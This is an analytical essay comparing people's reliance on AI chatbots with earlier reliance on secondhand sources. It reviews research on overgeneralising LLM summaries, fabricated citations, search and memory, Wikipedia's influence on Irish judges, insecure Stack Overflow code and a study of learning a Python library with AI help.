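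Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to generalise in these ways. Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained a broad generalisation 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation compared with a plain request for a summary.

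Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by several GPT models and DeepSeek with an earlier kind of source, the expert-written summaries of the same medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. The paper's abstract describes the LLM summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain one, which overstates the difference because odds are not the same as probabilities. If half of the expert summaries had contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 83% of the LLM summaries did.

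*Journal Watch* sets a high standard, however. Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated findings, so someone who used to learn about research from newspapers may lose less by switching to a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested only whether summaries went beyond their sources, and a broader conclusion can still be true.

The results may not apply to current models. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and companies have replaced them several times since. But the newer models in the study tended to generalise more than the older ones, so their successors may not generalise any less.

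An author who copies an overgeneralised AI summary into a paper makes an ordinary quotation error. The author still relies on a secondhand account of a real paper, so using AI here seems to differ only in degree from the older habit of citing unread papers, though some models' accounts have been less faithful than an expert's.

### References to papers that do not exist

LLMs can also invent references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) found that GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references it supplied for reviews of mental health research. The rate depends heavily on the tool. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) found that DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 references, while OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, invented none of 47. Gemini 2.5 Pro also invented none, but it mostly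 mentioned guidelines without enough detail to look them up.

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, so these tests do not show how many reach print. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026 as a research letter, "Fabricated citations". CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. For each reference with an identifier, software retrieved the identifier's record and compared it with the details in the citing paper. The software filtered out likely false alarms from the mismatches, searched four databases for the remaining references, and classed those found in none of them as fabricated.

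Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had one or two, but in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. The invented titles fitted the paper's narrow topic and were attributed to real urologists.

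The audit cannot show that LLMs caused the rise. Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may have become more active, and that changes in the archive's journal coverage may have contributed. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references in total. The timing does fit LLMs, since the rates rose steeply from mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to appear. But invented references predate chatbots. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning by F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources cited in medical papers are "occasionally even imaginary".

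Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the audit gave too little detail about its methods, though she called the findings serious (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). According to CIDRAP, the audit's automated system had a precision of 91%, so about 9 in 100 of the references it classed as fabricated would be false alarms.

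The audit probably missed more fabricated references than it wrongly counted. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Invented references are especially likely to be among these, because a paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own. According to Practical Neurology, the team also did not measure how many fabricated references its system missed.

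A second audit produced a much higher estimate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives and counted those they could not find. Some real references also fail to match, for instance because the source is obscure or the title contains an error, so the team subtracted the unmatched rate from before LLMs. By August 2025, the remaining excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of mainly social science preprints. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

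Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI-assisted writing. This strengthens the case that LLMs caused much of the rise, but neither audit shows where any single reference came from, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

Even specialists in language technology publish invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025, mostly from 2025. At a computing education conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 a year later, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

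### Misquoted and invented sources

Misquoting a paper is still far more common than inventing one. Consider a medical paper with 40 references, about as many as the Topaz team could check in an average paper. At 1.56 quotations per reference, it makes about 62 quotations. At the rates Baethge and Jergas found, these would contain about ten errors, five of them serious. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central, about one invented reference would appear for every nine such papers. At the Topaz audit's rate for early 2026, one would appear for every 176 papers. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different papers and years, but the gap is too large to be explained by those differences.

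Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Zhao and colleagues likewise think citing real papers for claims they do not make is more common and harder to detect than citing invented ones. Baethge and Jergas suggest that AI could make such errors more common or help editors catch them. They say their estimate of the error rate may be among the last that AI has hardly affected, which would make it a useful baseline for later studies.

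An invented reference does more damage to Hardwig's chain than a misquoted one. Suppose a surgeon reads that a technique halves the rate of complications, and looks up the source. If the source was misquoted, she may find that it studied a different technique or found a smaller benefit. She can then correct the claim and learn something about the real evidence. If the source does not exist, she learns only that the author had no such study. The claim may still be true, but she would have to start again to find out.

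This difference matters only to readers who check the source. Those who accept the claim unchecked are equally misled in both cases, and research on copied citations suggests that many authors do not check.

Invented references are easier to detect than misquotations, because a search for the title may be enough, while finding a misquotation requires reading the source. Software can do some of this searching, but not yet reliably. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so a person still has to check its results.

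Editors and reviewers miss most of these references too. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in them. Retraction Watch reported that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers at the time of the Topaz audit. Two former journal editors want any paper with an invented reference retracted. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on an invented reference, and correct the others.

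An invented reference can spread once it is in print, as the misprinted page number did. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but are already cited in other papers. Someone who searches there for an invented title may find an entry and conclude that the paper exists.

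## Web search and Wikipedia

Few readers look up a scientific paper's sources, but almost everyone with internet access looks up facts online. Psychologists were studying how this affects memory and confidence more than a decade before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers have also compared chatbots directly with web search, but rarely with books.

### Remembering where to look

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known early study, "Google Effects on Memory", in *Science* in 2011. In one of its four experiments, people typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them afterwards. Telling people to memorise the statements made no significant difference.

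In another experiment, the computer appeared to save each statement in one of six folders with names such as "Facts" and "Items". People later remembered about half of the folders but only about a quarter of the statements. Sparrow and colleagues took this as evidence that people remember where to find a fact better than the fact itself. But the folder test was easier, because people had to name one of only six folders and got a hint about the statement, such as that it concerned an ostrich, while they had to recall the statements without a hint.

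Sparrow and colleagues explain their results with transactive memory, a term Wegner coined in the 1980s. In a transactive memory system, each member of a group remembers some things and knows who remembers the rest. The Wilson Quarterly's *Internet hasn't so much diminished our memory as tweaked it* gives the example of a married couple in which the wife knows the family's Social Security numbers and the husband knows when the cars need an oil change. Medical Xpress' *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) points out that a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter can build a house together. In such a system, each can learn one trade in depth because the others know theirs.

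On this view, people rely on Google to remember things as they would rely on a spouse, but Google holds more information and is always available. Whether this reliance leaves people worse off depends on what they do with the memory they save, which the experiments did not measure.

Part of this well-known evidence has also failed to replicate. In a third experiment, Sparrow and colleagues asked people easy or hard trivia questions, then had them name the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, people took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google" and "Yahoo", apparently because they were distracted by thoughts of the internet. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment as one of 21 social science experiments they re-ran from *Nature* and *Science*, and they did not find the effect. They did not repeat the experiments with typed statements, so their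 result is not evidence for or against those.

None of the experiments required people to use the internet. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that people might also have forgotten trivia they had written in a notebook or told to a friend. If so, the Google effect is much the same as the one Thamus predicted for writing. It would probably apply to chatbots too, since someone who knows ChatGPT can supply the date of a treaty has no more reason to memorise it than someone who knows Google can.

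### Mistaking access for knowledge

Searching can also make people overrate what they know. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had one group search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while another group considered the same questions offline. Both groups then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, although they had not looked up any of the unrelated questions.

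Fisher and colleagues ran nine experiments to find out why. The searchers still rated themselves higher when both groups spent the same time on the same content, so their extra confidence did not come from better information. They were not more confident about everything. They also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the new questions. Searches that turned up nothing useful still raised people's ratings of themselves, which suggests that the act of searching matters more than what people find.

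The result seems fairly robust. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated it across four experiments. Participants rated their ability to explain things higher if they had searched for explanations than if they had read the same explanations without searching.

In an article on the research, Fisher recalls that people once had to phone a friend who was good at trivia or leaf through the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Google often displays an answer in a box, so people don't need to click on anything. This ease may make it harder for people to notice where their own knowledge ends. Chatbots make answers at least as easy to get, but their users search less, so they may resemble the readers in Eliseev and Marsh's study more than the searchers. Chatbots may inflate people's confidence less than Google does.

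### Wikipedia in the Irish courts

These experiments tested ordinary people on questions that mattered little to them. Judges have legal training, access to professional databases and a duty to give reasons for their decisions, which might make them much less likely to depend on an online summary. In Ireland, as in England and the United States, lower courts must follow the earlier decisions of higher courts, called precedents, and judges cite them to support their conclusions.

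Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, tested whether Wikipedia affects which precedents Irish judges cite. They first released the study in 2022, and the experiment itself dates from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. It worked as follows:

1. The team chose 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court and grouped them in pairs. The two decisions in a pair came from the same year and area of law, and judges had cited them about equally often.
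2. Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote a Wikipedia article about each decision.
3. The team picked one article from each pair at random, put it on Wikipedia and kept the other private.
4. They counted how often later judgments cited the 77 decisions with a public article and the 77 without one.

Random choice matters here because important cases attract both Wikipedia articles and citations. Comparing cases that already had articles with cases that did not could not have shown whether the articles made any difference. Ireland was a suitable place to test this because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases when the experiment began.

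In the year before the experiment, judges cited each decision about 0.52 times a month on average. A public article added about 0.12 citations a month, an increase of 23%. The overall result is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The effect was much clearer in the High Court, where an article raised citations by 66%, from 0.19 a month. The team found no significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

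Thompson and colleagues suggest that High Court judges have less time than judges in the two appeal courts and so rely on Wikipedia more. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the appeal courts had one for every 26. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the courts differ in other ways. For example, the High Court hears witnesses and has to establish what happened, whereas the appeal courts mostly take the facts as settled.

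The 66% increase amounts to only about ten extra High Court citations a month across all 77 decisions. Most of the articles did not go online until May 2020, and the team stopped counting citations at the end of that year, so the study does not show whether the effect lasted. The effect remained significant when the team left out any one of the pairs, so it did not depend on one unusual case.

Judges could cite a case more often without borrowing reasoning from Wikipedia. They might find the case there, then follow the link to the original judgment and study it carefully, using Wikipedia as a library catalogue. To test whether they also borrowed reasoning, the team compared the wording of later judgments with both the public and the unpublished articles. The judgments resembled the public articles more closely, which suggests that some of what the students wrote ended up in judges' legal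 arguments.

Material from Wikipedia may have reached the judges indirectly. Their assistants or the lawyers could have read the article, and the team had no access to the lawyers' written submissions. If a lawyer took a summary from Wikipedia and the judge took it from the lawyer, the judge relied on an expert, as Hardwig thinks reasonable, without knowing that the lawyer had relied on a student's article. The study did not examine whether this led to worse decisions.

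This is strong evidence that people adopted other people's reasoning before AI, because it comes from a profession whose job is to reason. Nobody stakes their reputation on a Wikipedia article or a chatbot's answer. However, every reader of a Wikipedia article sees the same text, so anyone who notices an error can correct it for everybody. A chatbot may give two lawyers different summaries of the same case, and neither lawyer can correct the other's summary.

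### What a search leaves to the searcher

Wikipedia gives readers a ready-made summary, while web search can leave much more of the work to them. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* lists the steps of a search as choosing keywords, inspecting the results, opening pages and comparing sources. Someone who wants to know when to plant tomatoes may find one page that recommends April and another that recommends late May. To decide between them, she has to notice that the first gardener lives somewhere warmer, and she then understands that the date depends on frost. A chatbot might tell her to plant them after the last frost, so she would get the right answer without working out why gardeners disagree.

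People often skip these steps even when they use a search engine. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to another website. Google's AI summaries probably explain part of the recent rise, but search engines were showing extracts from Wikipedia beside their results long before. Switching to a chatbot therefore removes very little active thinking for someone who wants a single fact, but it removes more when the question is broad and the sources disagree.

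Melumad and Yun tested broad questions of this sort by asking people to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then write advice about it for a friend. Some used an LLM and others followed links from an ordinary web search. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that both groups could continue for as long as they liked. The LLM users felt they had learned less, and they put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and less factual.

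The gap remained when Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, so it wasn't simply that the LLM supplied poorer information. This supports their view that people learn more when they combine sources themselves, since the two groups differed mainly in how much combining they had to do. In another version, everyone used Google, and people who saw its AI summary again did worse than those who saw ordinary results. Melumad also describes a version in which the LLM gave links to its sources. This did not solve the problem, because people had little interest in exploring the sources once they had read the summary.

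The researchers also had 1,501 other people judge the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. These readers found the advice from LLM users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025). The researchers conclude that LLMs may be less useful than web search for learning how to do something.

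### How far the search experiments can be trusted

The participants' own reports of how much they learned are the weakest part of this evidence. Fisher and colleagues found that searching inflates people's confidence in their knowledge. The web search users may therefore have felt they had learned more partly because they had searched, even if they knew no more than the LLM users.

The 1,501 readers avoid this problem, but they judged the advice rather than what its writers knew. Someone who learned a lot from ChatGPT but then wrote only two hurried sentences would seem to know very little. LLM users did put in less effort, which may explain some of the difference. A surprise gardening test a week later would have been better evidence of what each group had learned.

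Motivation is another limitation. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was, and that the topics may not have mattered much to them. This was true of both groups, so it cannot explain the gap between them. But people about to dig up their own lawn might question a chatbot more closely, which might narrow the gap.

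An earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), had similar findings. It reported that students who researched a scientific question with an LLM put in less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but explored the question in less depth. *Search or Chat?* found no significant difference, but it was far smaller than Melumad and Yun's study, so the two studies' results do not necessarily conflict.

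Even if the effect is real, it seems to come from ready-made summaries, which are older than AI. Chatbots clearly extend these summaries to nearly every question, including those too specific for anyone to have written an article about. If this explanation is right, chatbots differ from earlier sources in degree, though the difference could be large.

### Writing with ChatGPT or with Google

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, is better known than any of these experiments. Three groups of 18 people wrote essays in three sessions, one group with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no help. The researchers measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and calculated connectivity, or how closely the signals from different electrodes were related.

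The study reports that brain connectivity was strongest in the unaided group, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. People's sense of owning their essays followed the same order. If both results are sound, Google reduced people's mental engagement with their writing and ChatGPT reduced it further, as we would expect if the two tools differ in degree.

The results for memory were different. Shortly after writing in the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not quote correctly from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in the Google group and 2 of 18 in the group with no help. So for this task, recall seems to suffer only with the chatbot.

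This is probably because Google cannot write the essay. Someone who finds an argument on a website still has to put it into sentences that fit the question, unless she copies it word for word. ChatGPT can write those sentences too, and people have little reason to remember sentences they did not write. It is less clear what this implies about learning, because a student could understand her argument without remembering her exact words, or quote a sentence without understanding it.

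In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise this objection and several others. They say Kosmyna's team asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers, which would have been a better test of engagement. They also point out that people who used ChatGPT may have claimed less ownership of their essays because they had written less of them. In that case, the low ratings were accurate and do not show that ChatGPT weakened anyone's sense of being in control.

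Stanković and colleagues' main criticism is that the study's sample was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It had 54, and only 18 of them returned for a fourth session, in which people switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. Some comparisons of essays on a particular topic used only two to four essays per group.

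The EEG results are especially hard to interpret because the team appears to have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if the three groups did not differ at all, about 50 of 1,000 tests would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how consistently the correction was applied.

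The ordering of the three groups may not hold either, because the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands. In the beta band, the number of significant connections even favoured ChatGPT over writing unaided. Lower connectivity could also have causes other than less thought, such as lower motivation or a change of strategy.

Stanković and colleagues think the search group's good memory counts against the idea of "cognitive debt", Kosmyna and colleagues' term for the harm that builds up when people delegate thinking to a tool. If delegation caused this harm, people who delegated some of the work to Google should have done somewhat worse than people who delegated nothing. The argument is reasonable, but the critics' own complaint about sample size applies to it. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of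 up to about 20 percentage points between search and no help. The gap between ChatGPT and search is much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers call the study preliminary and list some of its limits. All the participants came from a few universities close to one another, and the analysis did not separate coming up with ideas from writing them down. The second limit matters most for a comparison with search. If ChatGPT users had thought of their own arguments and left only the phrasing to the chatbot, they might have missed much less practice than their poor memory for quotations suggests.

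### People who use both

In these experiments, each person used one tool at a time. Outside the laboratory, people can ask a chatbot to explain a topic and then check the answer on Google, or start with Google and give up halfway. Gholami and colleagues used web browsing records to study what people do in practice.

Their larger dataset comes from a panel of American internet users. They compared 4,394 people who started using LLMs regularly between August 2023 and January 2024 with people who had not yet started. After taking up LLMs, people visited a wider range of websites each week, not counting search engines and the LLMs themselves. They also searched more, but only at first. One would expect both measures to fall if people had stopped looking at sources because a chatbot had already answered their questions.

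The study also followed 308 volunteers in more detail from May 2025. Among those who used LLMs, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved one, and most of these also included a search engine. People visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions with both tools, 17.1 in sessions with search alone and just over 6 in sessions with an LLM alone.

Sessions with an LLM alone were also much shorter, so the last figure doesn't necessarily show that chatbots keep people from exploring the web. When Gholami and colleagues compared sessions of similar length by the same person, the number of sites no longer differed significantly between sessions with only an LLM and those with only search. Sessions with both tools still included about two more sites than sessions with search alone.

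Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that LLMs cause people to explore more. Someone planning a move abroad will probably use a chatbot, run many searches and visit dozens of sites in the same week because the task is complicated. People also visited more sites in sessions where a search engine displayed an AI summary (17.2, against 12.1 in sessions without a chatbot), but search engines tend to show these summaries for complicated questions. Gholami and colleagues also cite a study by Padilla and colleagues, based on data from the same company, in which people searched less after they started using LLMs.

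Browsing records can't show what anyone learned, either. People visited an outside website within five minutes after about 70% of their LLM queries and 64% of their searches. Some were presumably checking the answer. Others may have saved time by asking the chatbot and spent it elsewhere, which is one explanation Gholami and colleagues offer. For example, a person who asks ChatGPT to explain inflation and then visits five online shops has seen a wide range of websites without comparing any sources on inflation.

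The browsing study is therefore consistent with Melumad and Yun's finding that people with a summary had little interest in its sources, but it limits how far their results apply to everyday life. Their experiments show most directly what happens when people rely on a chatbot's summary instead of searching. Sessions with a chatbot and no search engine were rare among Gholami and colleagues' volunteers, though they may have become more common as chatbot use has grown.

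## Code copied from the web

Programmers have more reason than most people to copy what they find online, because code that solves one person's problem often solves someone else's. Since 2008, many have found such code on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. By August 2017, the site had about 14 million questions and 23 million answers.

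Many answers contain a snippet, a short piece of code that shows how to do what the question asks. For example, a programmer who wants to display a file's size as "2.4 MB" instead of a long string of digits can find a few lines that do the conversion. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) write that programmers regularly face a "build or borrow" question, whether to work out a solution themselves or copy one and adapt it.

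### How often programmers copied

Most Stack Overflow users seem to have copied code regularly. In 2015, Baltes and Diehl surveyed people active on both Stack Overflow and GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. Of the 122 who replied, 79% had copied or adapted a snippet within the past month, and 39% within the past week. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) reports a higher figure, with 64% of 87 surveyed visitors to the site reusing snippets at least once a week. But that survey recruited people through channels such as Facebook, a Thai technology site and an Italian university, so its sample may not be typical. Neither survey shows how common copying was among programmers who did not use Stack Overflow.

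In the survey of visitors, 62% never credited the posts they copied from. Baltes and Diehl also searched public projects on GitHub for copied snippets, and estimated that programmers credited at most a quarter of them as the site's licence requires. A copied citation at least names a source, but someone who reads an uncredited snippet may not realise it was copied.

The missing link can also do practical harm, because whoever maintains the program later can't check the source for corrections. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found 153 snippets that people had copied onto Stack Overflow from established open-source projects. In 100 cases, the project's programmers had since changed the code but the snippet had stayed the same. Ten of these outdated snippets contained bugs. Such a bug can spread in the same way as a misprinted page number in a citation, through people who never look at the original.

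These surveys did not test whether people understood what they copied. A highly ranked contributor to the site told Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues that "people blindly copy my code without even understanding what the code does". That is one person's impression, but other evidence suggests programmers often missed serious problems.

### Insecure snippets in Android apps

When a banking app connects to the bank, it should check a certificate that proves it has reached the bank's computer and not an attacker's. A programmer who gets a certificate error while testing an app can remove the error with a snippet that makes the app accept every certificate. The app then works, but an attacker could now pose as the bank, and nothing on the screen would show it.

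In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 4,019 security-related Android snippets from the site to find out how far such code had spread. They labelled some by hand as secure or insecure and used these to train software that labelled the rest, which gave them 1,161 insecure snippets. They then searched for copies in about 1.3 million Android apps.

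Of these apps, 15.4% contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet. That is nearly 200,000 apps, or about 15% of the total. An app can contain several snippets, so this does not mean that 97.9% of copied snippets were insecure. Still, only about 29% of the security-related snippets on the site were insecure, so programmers were clearly not avoiding the insecure ones.

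A match between an app and a snippet does not prove that the app's programmer visited Stack Overflow. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues showed that people also copy code from open-source projects to the site, so some programmers may have taken the same lines directly from a project, though they would still have been using someone else's insecure code.

### Books, manuals and Stack Overflow compared

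Programmers might have written insecure code whatever they consulted. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 54 people, most of them students, who had some experience writing Android apps. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books, one of which was about Android security. The fourth group could use any of these or anything else on the web.

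Everyone had four tasks, such as storing a user's password on the phone, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and the researchers made sure that a secure solution was available in each source. They did not tell participants that they were interested in security. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give these results in a later article on the experiment:

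| What people could use | Solutions that worked | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks and the documentation group 40%, but each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with 3 from the documentation group. This could matter a great deal in a real job, because a programmer knows to keep trying when her code doesn't work, but may well release insecure code that does.

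People rarely seemed to think about security. The researchers asked them to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks they never mentioned it. This rate did not differ significantly between groups, so the documentation group probably wrote more secure code because its source contained better examples. On this evidence, people's code was about as safe as the source they copied, which is a clear case of epistemic dependence.

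Members of the free-choice group spent some time reading the official documentation, but as the time limit approached they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow. The 14 professional programmers solved slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

### Is ChatGPT's code less secure?

In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared Stack Overflow's answers with ChatGPT's. They gave ChatGPT the full text of security-related questions from the site, then used software to look for vulnerabilities in 108 code snippets from each source. The software found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in Stack Overflow's.

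ChatGPT's snippets had about 18% fewer vulnerabilities in total, but the difference was not significant when Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets in pairs. A few bad snippets can add a lot to a total, and one from Stack Overflow had 24 vulnerabilities. At least one vulnerability appeared in 87 of ChatGPT's snippets and 83 of Stack Overflow's. ChatGPT more often wrote passwords or secret keys directly into the code, while only Stack Overflow's answers misused random number generators in a way that makes the numbers easier to predict.

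This comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it compared GPT-3.5, which companies replaced long ago, with human answers from 2008 to 2017. More recent work has tended to test LLMs without comparing them with Stack Overflow. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that at least 73% of the snippets from seven AI tools were vulnerable. But the prompts covered tasks where security mistakes are common, and the tools included models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. Without Stack Overflow answers to the same tasks, this figure cannot show whether AI has made copied code more or less secure.

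### Learning a new library

Security tests check the finished code but don't measure what people learn by producing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning in an experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

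The participants had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio helps a program get on with other work while it waits for something, such as a download. None of the participants had used it before. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up task without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. The other was to fetch records and cope with any that were missing.
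3. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside their code. It could see what they had written and could supply a full, correct solution to both tasks.
4. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions about how Trio works, what a piece of code does and why another piece fails.

The control group and the AI group could both search the web, and both had written instructions with examples. The experiment therefore measures what a chatbot adds to the help that programmers already had.

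According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the AI group did better than only about 23% of the control group. The difference is nearly four times the 0.19 SD loss among students who practised mathematics with GPT-4, although the two experiments tested very different things. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

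In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, roughly 23 minutes against 25, and the difference was not significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The typical control group member ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the control group's errors, such as starting a function without telling the program to wait for its result, came from misunderstanding Trio itself. The gap in scores was also widest on questions about finding faults in code. These results fit the explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately.

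Shen and Tamkin chose Trio partly because it is less well known than an older alternative, judging by the number of Stack Overflow questions about each. People in the control group were therefore less likely to find a ready-made solution than they would have been with a popular library. If they could have pasted a complete answer from the web, they might have learned as little as the people who pasted one from the chatbot. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it does not show how much web search itself reduced learning.

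### How people used the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
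| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the control group's average, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This suggests that a chatbot does little harm to people who use it to understand the code, and that most of the loss comes from people who leave the work to it.

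But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. The groups are also tiny, and an average of two people's scores is weak evidence about anyone else.

People who typed out the chatbot's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. This seems to fit Schopenhauer's comparison of reading to tracing a teacher's pencil lines.

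### Goedecke's objections

The software engineer Sean Goedecke says in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people obviously learn less from a task when they hand it to an AI. He mostly disputes what follows from that.

He argues that the experiment understates how much time AI saves, because about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the code it gave them. Without these people, he says, AI users were 25% faster. He is probably right that most programmers would paste the code. But leaving out people because of what they did during the experiment undoes the random assignment, since the control group still includes its slowest typists.

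Goedecke also points out that companies pay programmers to deliver working software, not to learn. An engineer who avoids AI may learn more and still be worse at the job. He suggests that programmers may have to set aside time for study in future, as doctors do. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks programmers should never delegate. It does not help much if companies want the time saved to be spent on producing more software, and programmers still need to know enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

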